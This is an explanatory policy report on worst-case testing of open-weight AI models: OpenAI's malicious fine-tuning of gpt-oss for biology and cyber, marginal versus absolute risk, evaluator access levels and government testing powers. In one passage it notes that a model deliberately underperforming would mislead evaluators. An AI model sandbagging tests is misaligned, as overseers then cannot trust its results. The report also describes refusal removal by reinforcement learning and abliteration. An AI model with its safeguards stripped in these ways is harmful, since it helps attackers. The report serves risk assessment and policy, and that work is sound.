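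OpenAI assessed the results under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing models that could cause severe harm. A model reaches the framework's High level if it significantly increases existing risks of such harm. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without the model. The framework also covers AI systems that speed up AI research. The researchers did no malicious fine-tuning for that category because gpt-oss was not close to the High level and they thought a little more training was unlikely to change this.

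### How OpenAI trained and tested the model

Wallace and colleagues removed refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusal rates fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The researchers tested this anti-refusal version alongside the fully trained ones, which helps separate the effect of compliance from that of further training.

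For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser, because OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially improved scores on tests of biological risk. They also trained it on tasks that draw on expert knowledge and on finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the written instructions for experiments. They added the protocol exercises because early results showed the model was furthest behind human experts on this skill.

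For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, giving it a command line, standard security tools and a browser. OpenAI kept the professional-level challenges out of the training to use as a final test, and used a separate public benchmark to decide when to stop training. The final tests also included five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a series of steps to reach a goal.

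A model with a browser can look up the answers to published challenges. The researchers blocked websites that contained solutions, and any page that contained the hidden string or, in most cases, the name of the challenge. They saw no cheating with the browser in the cybersecurity work.

OpenAI compared the trained models with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below the High level. If the trained gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it was presumably below High as well. For biology, OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3. It also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

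### Biology results

The trained model did well on questions about biological knowledge but was worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. The table combines results and expert scores from the study with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Trained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
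| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on things specialists rarely write down | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' consensus | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Find and fix mistakes in published protocols | 42% for the median expert, 54% for a higher standard | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find and fix mistakes in protocols that are not online | 36.4% for a strong individual | Below the experts |

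The trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on Tacit Knowledge and lower on the other three tests. On four further tests that the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio ran itself, the trained model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio's full assessment also included biological design tasks and manual attempts to get harmful help from the model. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found that the trained gpt-oss was less reliable than o3 and gave answers with less depth.

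Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gain in biology to compliance and browsing. Neither requires the model to have learned much biology, and browsing lets it use information that may not be in its weights. An attacker would benefit from either, but could get much of the same benefit by removing the refusals and adding a browser, without spending heavily on biology training.

Protocol debugging is a useful test because people often need help working out why an experiment failed. The model can't process images, which also limits its help with laboratory work that depends on seeing the result. The researchers tried using more compute on each question by taking the most common answer from several copies of the model, but this did not raise the Tacit Knowledge score.

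### Why halving the biology data had no visible effect

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned about biology by filtering hazardous material out of the pretraining data and cutting several biology-related collections by about half. To see whether the cut had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with OpenAI o4-mini, a closed model that does about as well on general tests but whose training didn't include the same cut. They gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training and expected it to do better at biology, but the two models did about equally well.

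The researchers did not test why. One likely reason is that most facts in a collection remain after half of it is cut. If a fact appears in five documents and each has an even chance of removal, all five will disappear only about 3% of the time (0.5<sup>5</sup>). The model may need only a few examples of the fact to learn it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did lose knowledge of hazardous biology, but their developers had tried to remove the subject rather than reduce the amount of text about it. The two OpenAI models also differ in other ways, which could have hidden a small effect.

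The comparison is weaker evidence about OpenAI's filter, because the study doesn't report whether o4-mini's data went through a similar filter. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers may not quickly gain much by pretraining gpt-oss further on biology, but they acknowledge that restoring the filtered documents, which they did not try, might have made the model more capable.

### Cybersecurity results

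The cybersecurity training made little difference. The model's score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and ended 3 percentage points below o3's. On the cyber ranges, every model scored 0% without help. Wallace and colleagues imply that some scenarios were solvable with hints, but OpenAI states in the model card that no model solved any, even with hints.

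The changes that had helped most in biology were of little use in cybersecurity. The released gpt-oss never refused the tasks, so anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove. The trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%.

Most of the failures had little to do with security. The model wasted time on slow commands, had trouble using its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. It had already been trained extensively in this kind of work, so the researchers weren't surprised that more training on security exercises added little. They also tried training it to imitate a stronger model and letting it choose among several possible next steps, but no method added more than four percentage points.

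An attacker can also run the model repeatedly until it succeeds. Wallace and colleagues estimated the benefit by fitting a curve to the share of challenges that the model solved at least once in *k* attempts:

*P*(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*<sup>*a*</sup></sup>.

Here *p* is the success rate for a single attempt and *a* reflects how independent the attempts are, with 1 meaning fully independent. When *a* is lower, the model tends to fail the same way each time, so retrying helps less. For example, with a *p* of 20%, reaching 75% would take 7 attempts if *a* were 1 but 39 if *a* were 0.5.

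The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. This number is uncertain because OpenAI's standard test uses only 16 attempts per challenge, and if the curve relies on a similar number, the estimate goes far beyond the data. The researchers think that so many attempts may be practical for a well-funded attacker privately searching open-source code for flaws. On a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably be noticed.

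### What the study may have missed

OpenAI's model card describes the capture-the-flag results as probable lower bounds, since better software around the model or better elicitation could raise them substantially. The same is true of the biology results. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training sets that didn't cover everything relevant. For example, the sets had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also gave the model only basic tools, although earlier research had found that systems in which one copy of a model delegates work to others could improve performance.

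The tests were also proxies for harm. Most covered individual steps that an attacker might find difficult, not a whole project. The study did not compare how people performed on a task with and without the model, so it did not measure uplift directly.

Wallace and colleagues argue that a model that does badly on the cyber ranges lacks skills it would need to carry out attacks on its own, though a good score wouldn't prove it was at the High level. This is reasonable for an attacker who leaves everything to the model, but a human expert who takes over when the model gets stuck could still benefit from one that scores 0%.

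### Marginal and absolute risk

OpenAI also assessed how much danger releasing gpt-oss would add beyond the tools attackers already had. This increase is the release's marginal risk, while its absolute risk is the danger from the model itself. If a model only matches others that anyone can download, its marginal risk is small, even if all of them are dangerous.

On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The maliciously fine-tuned version was generally the most capable open model, but often by a small margin. It was clearly ahead of all of the other three only on TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability without substantially advancing the frontier. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, they describe the net new harm as limited.

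OpenAI did not give the rival models the same training or tools as gpt-oss. The rivals would probably have improved too, so the comparison likely exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. This makes it a cautious way to estimate marginal risk. But the study did not measure how dangerous the other models could become, which would matter to a government concerned about open-weight models in general.

The comparison with o3 could err in the other direction. In biology, OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3, which does not refuse requests and which attackers could not access. This version stood in for what attackers could get from the ordinary o3 by tricking it into complying or by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. If they get less from those methods than they would from the helpful-only version, gpt-oss added more to their options than the comparison suggests.

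Marginal risk also depends on when it is measured. OpenAI started with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main open-weight comparison and added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when they came out during the study. It relied on these newer models to conclude that gpt-oss did not significantly advance open-weight capabilities in biology. gpt-oss would have appeared riskier if OpenAI had finished the study before their release.

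A rule that considers only marginal risk can let total risk keep growing. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on some test, a score of 70 is dangerous, and developers may release any model that scores at most 5 points above existing ones. If each new release adds 3 points, every one will pass, and the seventh will score 71. Wallace and colleagues warn about this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

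*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers regularly review how risk accumulates over successive releases. It was written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. It proposes treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because the developer can't monitor the model's use or withdraw it. Developers would suspend the release of any model that crossed an absolute "red line", however capable rival models were.

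### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI sent them a draft of the paper, details of the training data and transcripts from an earlier experiment with o4-mini, and answered questions at a meeting. The reviewers' recommendations had to deal with elicitation or further tests, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

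METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. The test could therefore have been especially important in deciding whether a model was at the High level. The models' scores on an earlier version had been too high, so OpenAI corrected the problem and retested all the models. METR also asked OpenAI to train the model on tasks more like ProtocolQA and to separate refusals from real failures.

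According to METR, OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight. The difference may come from METR's request for clear criteria for the High level, which METR considered only partly addressed and left out of its total. OpenAI reports acting on 11 of the three reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 most urgent.

OpenAI has not published its criteria for the High level. It told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the trained gpt-oss did not reach High. Outsiders can check whether the scores support the comparison with o3, but not how OpenAI got from the scores to this conclusion.

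METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account of the review. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. The comparison was part of METR's discussion of the High criteria, the urgent recommendation on which it was least satisfied. The review is therefore informed criticism of the method, but not a fully independent audit.

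### What a government would need to repeat the study

A government evaluator can easily get the weights of a published open-weight model, but would also need enough computing power and engineers who can run reinforcement learning on a very large model. Newer, larger models make this harder. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes a 975-billion-parameter model that needs at least 2 terabytes of graphics-processor memory just to run uncompressed, and training it with the usual methods would take considerably more. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 20 times as many as gpt-oss-120b.

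The evaluator would need experts in biology and cybersecurity to prepare training tasks and separate, unpublished tests. Governments may have an advantage if their own specialists can write questions that are too sensitive for a company to use. The evaluator would also have to keep the trained model secure, since it would be more dangerous than the original. OpenAI did not release its maliciously fine-tuned weights.

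A fair estimate of marginal risk would require giving the rival models the same training. OpenAI trained one model in two subjects, so including three rivals would raise the number of subject-specific training runs from two to eight, which might be too expensive. An evaluator could save money by testing the anti-refusal version first. If that version already exceeds the level considered dangerous, the evaluator doesn't need further training to conclude that the worst case does too.

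The evaluator should set that level before seeing any results and publish it if possible. It should also record the cost of each stage, which OpenAI did not report. The evaluator would need the developer's cooperation to test a model before its release.

### Attempts on stronger models in 2026

The American company Thinking Machines has repeated part of OpenAI's method on two newer models, Inkling (released on 15 July 2026) and Inkling-Small (released on 30 July). Inkling is probably stronger than gpt-oss. Thinking Machines reports that Inkling scored 87.2% on the hardest version of GPQA, while gpt-oss-120b scored 80.1% without tools in OpenAI's tests, though the two companies may have run the test differently.

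Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes fine-tuning both models to comply with harmful requests and then testing them on weapons-related and cyber tasks. The fine-tuning corresponds to OpenAI's anti-refusal stage. The company found no new uplift and judged the models comparable to existing open-weight models. It does not describe any training to make the models better at the hazardous subjects, and it gives no scores for the altered versions. Its conclusion is mainly about marginal risk, although it accepts that it is not enough to show that a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous capability.

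Other studies have also only removed refusals. Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 study of Kimi K2.5, in which an expert needed less than $500 of computing and about ten hours to reduce the model's refusal rate from 100% to 5%. Anthropic's work on GLM-5.3 used abliteration, which doesn't train a model to be better at hacking.

Tse and colleagues call worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before an open-weight release. They say vetted security partners tested GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before Z.ai published the weights, but they do not mention malicious fine-tuning in their account of the release.

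Governments have tested stronger open-weight models too. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and later tested Kimi K3 with UK AISI. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The exercise differed from OpenAI's, and the evaluators gave Kimi K3 initial access to a network with no active defenders, but none of the models in OpenAI's 2025 study completed any of that study's cyber ranges unaided.

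TechInformed mentions no fine-tuning of Kimi K3, and Moonshot AI, its developer, published the weights only after the test. Neither agency appears to have published a repeat of OpenAI's full study on a stronger model, though either could have done one in private. The 2025 finding that cybersecurity training added little may not apply to Kimi K3, because many of gpt-oss's failures came from weak general skills, such as using tools and managing time. A model that is better at these might benefit more from specialised training.

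## What holding the weights adds to other forms of access

OpenAI could train gpt-oss however it liked because it owned the model. Unless the weights are already public, outside evaluators depend on the access a developer gives them, which ranges from an ordinary user account to a full copy of the weights. More access lets an evaluator learn more about what an attacker could do. But most of the benefit comes from being able to change the model, which evaluators can sometimes do without a copy of the weights.

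### Five kinds of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access to a model into three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, an evaluator can send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access also lets the evaluator see part of the model's internal activity and some of the probabilities behind its answers, and fine-tune the model on data of their choice. With white-box access, the evaluator can see all the internal activity and choose the loss function, the formula that training is designed to minimise.

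Seeing a model's output probabilities can save a lot of work. If a model has a 2% chance of giving the right answer to a question, an evaluator who asks 100 times still has a 13% chance of never seeing that answer (0.98<sup>100</sup>). Reading the answer's probability once would show that the model can give it.

A helpful-only version of a model can reveal far more about dangerous capabilities than the public product, but using it still counts as black-box access because the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs. An evaluator can have white-box access without a copy of the weights, by working through an interface to the developer's servers or at the developer's offices.

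*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI report, adopts these levels and distinguishes reading a model's internals from changing them. It puts fine-tuning at the middle level and full power to change the model at the top. The framework draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. It excludes open models and testing by government regulators, so it applies only indirectly to agencies such as UK AISI.

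Neither framework distinguishes full access on the developer's machines from holding a copy of the weights. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) make this distinction in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, using the term "de facto white-box" for an arrangement in which evaluators can run any process on the model but can't copy its weights. The table compares the five kinds of access that matter most for worst-case testing.

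| Access | What an evaluator can find out | What the evaluator still can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | What users can get despite the filters and refusals | What the model could do without them |
| Helpful-only version | What the model can do when it complies | What further training would add, and how much it costs to remove the safeguards |
| Fine-tuning through the developer's interface | What training on the evaluator's own data adds | The effect of methods that the interface doesn't offer |
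| Full access on the developer's machines | Nearly everything an attacker with the weights could do | The results of tests that the evaluator must hide from the developer or run after access ends |
| Possession of the weights | The same, in private and without a time limit | Anything the evaluator lacks the computing power, data or skill to try |

An evaluator who can use only the public product has to wait for its release, and request limits may then leave them with too few results to draw a firm conclusion.

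Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates, and white-box access when a model is far more capable than earlier ones or when the decision to release it depends on the results. They also consider fine-tuning access especially valuable if others will be able to modify the model. By this reasoning, evaluators should have deep access to a frontier open-weight model before its release.

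These recommendations come from earlier research and expert opinion, not from experiments that compared the levels. The three publications also aren't independent, since Tlaie co-wrote two of them and Hurel and colleagues took their levels from Charnock and colleagues.

### Is a helpful-only version enough?

A developer could reasonably object that outsiders don't need to alter a model if the company gives them a helpful-only version. The company knows its model best and can remove the refusals without sharing the weights. Charnock and colleagues agree that a helpful-only version with the safety filters switched off gives evaluators a better idea of the model's upper limits.

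OpenAI's results for gpt-oss support this view. Training in biology and cybersecurity added little to what the model could do once it stopped refusing and could browse the web, so an evaluator who had only the anti-refusal version and gave it a browser would probably have come close to the full study's result.

But an evaluator can't know this about a new model without doing the training. Let *P* be the public version's score on a hazardous task, *H* the helpful-only version's score, and *C*(*B*) again the best score an attacker could get with budget *B*. The gap between the public score and the worst case is

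*C*(*B*) − *P* = (*H* − *P*) + (*C*(*B*) − *H*).

Testing the helpful-only version measures *H* − *P*, the gain from compliance. It leaves *C*(*B*) − *H*, the gain from further training, unknown.

In an invented example, two models both score 5 as released and 66 after the best attack, a gain of 61 points. The first model's helpful-only version scores 60, which reveals 55 of those points, or 90%. The second model's developer filtered hazardous text out of pretraining, so its helpful-only version scores only 28, which reveals 23 points, or 38%. An evaluator who saw only the 28 might conclude that the second model was safe to release.

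The evaluator also has to trust the developer's preparation of the helpful-only version. The evaluator can easily count leftover refusals, but lost ability is harder to detect. FAR.AI found that fine-tuning away refusals can make a model less able, so a hurried developer could hand over a version that complies with requests but performs noticeably worse. The evaluator can compare it with the public version on harmless tasks, but not on the hazardous ones that the public version refuses. A model that deliberately underperforms would cause the same difficulty. The developer could help by explaining how it prepared the version and sharing its own test results.

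A helpful-only version doesn't show evaluators how hard the safeguards are to remove, because the developer has already removed them. This matters little for refusals, which researchers have cheaply removed from many open-weight models. It matters much more when the developer has filtered the training data, because the cost of restoring the missing knowledge is one of the main things an official needs to know.

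Whether a helpful-only version is enough therefore depends on the decision it informs. For a closed model that customers can't fine-tune, testing that version gives a fairly cautious estimate of what someone who got past the safeguards could do. If the developer plans to publish the weights, or a thief might take them, the score is only a lower bound on what someone could do by fine-tuning the model, so a low score would not rule out dangerous capabilities.

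### Fine-tuning on the developer's servers

Developers could answer much of this criticism by letting evaluators fine-tune the model on the company's servers. Evaluators would send training data through an interface and test the result without receiving the weights. Some customers can already do something similar. Charnock and colleagues give the example of fine-tuning GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service.

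Fine-tuning through a developer's interface would be enough for several of the tests that researchers have run on open-weight models, such as Deeb and Roger's check for facts that survive unlearning. Evaluators could also train a model on expert answers in biology this way. To measure how much information the model took from its training data, they would need the probability the model gave to each answer, which the developer could return through the same interface.

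Other tests need more than a basic fine-tuning service. For reinforcement learning, the developer's servers would have to run the evaluator's scoring program and often give the model tools such as a command line. Abliteration requires viewing the model's internal activity and editing its weights. Durability tests require control over the training run. A developer could allow all of this, but that would amount to white-box access.

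The developer would also have to switch off any screening of the training data. Charnock and colleagues specify "unfiltered" fine-tuning for this level of access. If the service rejects examples of hazardous answers, the evaluator learns how well the screening works but not what the model could do after training on those examples.

Secrecy may be a greater problem for governments. The most useful training data for a weapons-related test could be classified, so an agency may be unable to send it to a company's servers. A developer that saw the data would also learn which dangers the government was investigating, and could prepare its next model for the same test.

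Evaluators often have little time as well. According to Charnock and colleagues, UK AISI and the private evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods or rerun failed tests. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days in most cases. Fine-tuning makes short deadlines harder to meet, because the evaluator has to prepare data, train the model, test it and often start again.

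Evaluators can use hosted fine-tuning to learn what training in a particular subject adds without holding the weights, provided the developer permits the right data and allows enough time. Hosted fine-tuning is a poorer substitute for testing how much effort a safeguard withstands, because the result depends on trying many different attacks.

### What a copy adds to full access

Full access on the developer's machines removes the technical limits of a fine-tuning service. An evaluator who can inspect and change everything could repeat nearly every experiment that researchers have run on open-weight models. A copy of the weights would give the evaluator control over these experiments, but wouldn't make them more powerful.

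With a copy of the weights, the evaluator can use secret data, repeat a test without asking the developer and keep the results private. It can also return to the model when someone invents a better attack. Qi and colleagues could overturn the claims for two tamper-resistant safeguards because the defended models were still available to test. Charnock and colleagues consider lasting access to the same version important for checking results. A developer could provide lasting access on its own servers, but it would have to keep old models running and continue to give the evaluator access.

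Security advice, however, favors limiting access. Hurel and colleagues base their recommended controls on principles such as time-limited access and giving evaluators no more access than they need. These are sensible precautions against a leak, but they make it harder to retest a safeguard a year later.

The weights alone also leave out much of what an evaluator would like to know. Charnock and colleagues treat information about a model as separate from access to it, and suggest that developers could disclose which topics they excluded from training, how much hazardous material got past the filters and how they trained the model to refuse. Without this information, an evaluator who has only downloaded an open-weight model may have to guess which knowledge to try to restore.

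An evaluator with a copy of a closed model can't tell from the copy alone whether customers will get the same version. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change considerably during the 20 business days before release. With an open-weight model, the evaluator can compare the copy with the published file.

Each copy of a model's weights is another target for thieves. Hurel and colleagues identify seven kinds of security risk from outside access, including theft of the model, accidental exposure, stolen login details and access that continues after it should have ended. Charnock and colleagues consider white-box access the riskiest level, but expect remote interfaces or on-site work to reduce the risk. A government that held a frontier model's weights would need security at least as good as the developer's, or its safety test would make theft more likely.

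Full access without a copy is not easy to arrange either. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation but consider it unfeasible at present. Secure enclaves, which protect data while programs are using it, could let evaluators work on a model remotely without copying it. Charnock and colleagues think such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them at scale. Existing enclaves also require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

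### What access governments have had

Public records of American testing describe developers providing models with weaker safeguards, not transferring weights. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

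NIST does not mention fine-tuning or holding weights, and does not say how many evaluations used altered models. A model with "reduced" safeguards may still refuse some requests, which would lower its scores. Classified testing does not imply that evaluators hold the weights, since a developer could run a model in a secure environment without letting them copy or train it.

UK AISI and CAISI's access to Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI launched the model and four days before its deadline for publishing the weights, so the agencies tested a hosted version. They ran only some of their cyber tests and attributed this to the hosting setup.

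Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in an average of 20. In the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

The two most reliable closed models completed the whole network attack in six and seven of their ten attempts. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 45%.

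UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards of the American closed models to reduce refusals. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so refusals probably had little effect on its scores. The agencies mention no fine-tuning, so their results are best treated as a lower bound on what someone with the weights could get Kimi K3 to do. They updated the assessment on 12 August, after Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, but it still contains only the selected tests.

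CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after Z.ai published the model and too late to influence the release. It rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The UK AI Security Institute reached the same conclusion for narrow cyber tasks, but found GLM-5.2 closer to the older Opus 4.5 in longer exercises.

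NIST later also assessed GLM-5.3, but Reuters' *Chinese AI model completes complex cyberattacks in tests, raises concerns* doesn't mention any fine-tuning in that assessment. NIST could have fine-tuned the model because its weights were public.

The American government has also run a closed model on its own hardware. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August that its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3. The laboratory planned to use Venado for national security research, including work on ageing plutonium and on guardrails against biological threats. Running o3 on Venado presumably required having its weights there in some form, but the laboratory did not say whether its staff could read, copy or train them.

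The government can have enough computing power for at least the simpler tests. Venado, for example, has 2,560 of NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips. Anthropic's work on removing refusals from GLM-5.3 took about 2,200 GPU hours, which all of Venado could in principle supply in less than an hour. A testing agency would still need time on the machine and the developer's permission to alter the model.

None of these public accounts describes a government fine-tuning a closed model's weights, though an agency may have done so in secret. UK AISI asked developers for access to a fine-tuning API in 2024, and its researchers have since fine-tuned many open models, but neither fact shows that a developer agreed to the request.

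### Legal powers to demand access

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill, S. 2938, that would give the government a clear right to ask for weights. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would require developers to give the Department of Energy the materials it needed for testing, which could include a model's weights, code and training data. The bill covers models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Developers who refused would face fines of at least $1 million a day and could not release the model.

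The bill counts an open release as deployment, so the Department of Energy could test an open-weight model while its developer could still change or withhold it. The testers would need to be about as skilled as sophisticated attackers, though the bill does not specifically require fine-tuning. The department also oversees Los Alamos, which gives it access to classified computers that CAISI may not have.

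The Senate referred S. 2938 to its commerce committee the day it was introduced. The bill will have no legal force unless Congress passes it, and in late 2026 the government still relied on voluntary arrangements with developers.

The European Union already has some power to compel access. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or when the information the developer has provided is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act. The Commission may request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It can fine a developer that refuses access.

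Article 92 mentions source code but not weights. A model's source code is the software for training or running it and doesn't contain what the model has learned. The phrase "further appropriate technical means" may cover fine-tuning access or even a copy of the weights. But a developer could argue, correctly for many tests, that hosted fine-tuning would serve the Commission's purpose at less risk.

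The EU's code of practice is more specific. Hurel and colleagues report that signatories commit to giving independent evaluators access, where appropriate, to a model's internal components and to versions without safeguards. The code does not specify which level of access is appropriate, and Charnock and colleagues think its wording could cover anything from black-box to white-box access, depending on the standard applied.

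### CAISSI in late 2026

Access to weights is of little use to an agency that lacks the staff and money to work with them. CAISSI (formerly CAISI) receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the centre still had no permanent leader, with the head of NIST filling in.

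CAISSI's budget would limit how many models it could test in depth. OpenAI's gpt-oss study assumed an attacker with at least $1 million to spend on computing. Spending that much on one model would take a tenth of CAISSI's annual budget, before paying for staff or experts. Removing refusals costs far less, so the centre could probably afford to do that for every major open-weight release.

The government has also restricted what CAISI publishes. In June, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented a new executive order. White House officials also told it to take down the announcement of the May agreements. CAISI continued to evaluate models internally. In November, AP reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that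 officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

Some reports nevertheless appeared after the June instruction. CAISI and UK AISI published their Kimi K3 results in July. CAISI's full assessment of GLM-5.2 includes a stock market figure from 17 July, so it must have come out on or after that date. NIST's findings on GLM-5.3 were public by October. All three concern Chinese models whose weights were open or soon would be. The most likely explanation is that the restriction applied mainly to American models, but officials may also have made exceptions or tightened the rules later.

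If that is correct, the centre publishes its findings on models that outsiders can test themselves but keeps its findings on closed American models private. The public would then have to rely on developers' own reports about the closed models, which are the hardest for outsiders to check.

The White House completed a separate testing framework in August, under an executive order of 2 June. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a voluntary framework that measures whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released it. Without the text, outsiders can't check whether it covers open-weight models or allows evaluators to fine-tune them. Either way, a framework for American models would leave out GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

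Private auditors may do more of the testing. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026) reported in December that companies that signed a voluntary accord with President Trump had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The companies also want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 to assess whether they are keeping to the accord. But AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or do without them, according to the fuller version of AP's November report carried by the Mexican news outlet N+. An auditor would therefore have to negotiate for fine-tuning access, as CAISSI does.

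## How well fine-tuned results predict what attackers could do

Suppose an evaluator gets all the access it wants, fine-tunes a model, and reports that it now scores 62% on a test of hazardous biology. The official who reads the result wants to know what people could do with the same weights. To get from the score to an answer, the official has to accept four premises:

- The evaluator tried at least as hard as the attacker would to make the model capable.
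- A model that does well on the test will also help with the real task.
- The model's help is what the attacker lacks.
- The estimate stays valid after the weights leave the developer's control.

The model will look safer than it is if the evaluator didn't try hard enough, and more dangerous than it is if the test is easier than the real task. Both errors can affect the same score, which may then underestimate what one attacker could do and overestimate what another could.

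### Trying as hard as the attacker

The worst case *C*(*B*) is the highest score that any method within budget *B* could produce, and an evaluator tries only some of those methods. If *E* is the evaluator's best score, then

*E* ≤ *C*(*B*).

Trying another method can raise *E* but can't lower it. An elicited score is therefore a lower bound on the worst case, provided the evaluator kept to the budget and the score reflects real ability rather than, say, test answers that leaked into the training data.

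An official deciding whether a release is safe would rather have a ceiling, a level the attacker won't exceed. If *A* is the best score a particular attacker would reach, *E* is a ceiling for that attacker only when *A* ≤ *E*. The evaluator can expect this if the attacker has less computing power, data, time and skill, and if the evaluator searched thoroughly enough to find a method at least as good as the attacker's. A rich laboratory that tries only one method hasn't established a ceiling for any attacker, because even an amateur might find a better method by chance.

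OpenAI's study of gpt-oss shows how hard it is to meet both conditions. OpenAI probably had better software for reinforcement learning than most attackers, but it used fairly small training sets and gave the model only basic tools. The model's scores are a plausible upper limit on what a small criminal group could achieve, but a large team that spends a year on the problem might well exceed them.

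Evaluators often know that they haven't elicited a model's full capabilities. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, acknowledges that its setup probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, because the institute made no special effort to elicit their best performance. Even evaluators who make that effort can miss a stronger attack. An attack that UK AISI had kept secret from its research partners beat the partners' best fine-tuning on five of 65 unlearned models.

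Comparing models at equal numbers of tokens can also understate what an attacker with a fixed budget could do with a cheap model. UK AISI gave every model up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at a simulated network attack. At advertised prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Retrying helps less when a model keeps failing in the same way, and the institute warns that actual computing costs may differ.

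Fine-tuned results can also overestimate what an attacker could do. A score that took specialists and a large computing cluster to produce is too high for a person working alone with a laptop, if that person has to do all the work.

### Thieves and downloaders

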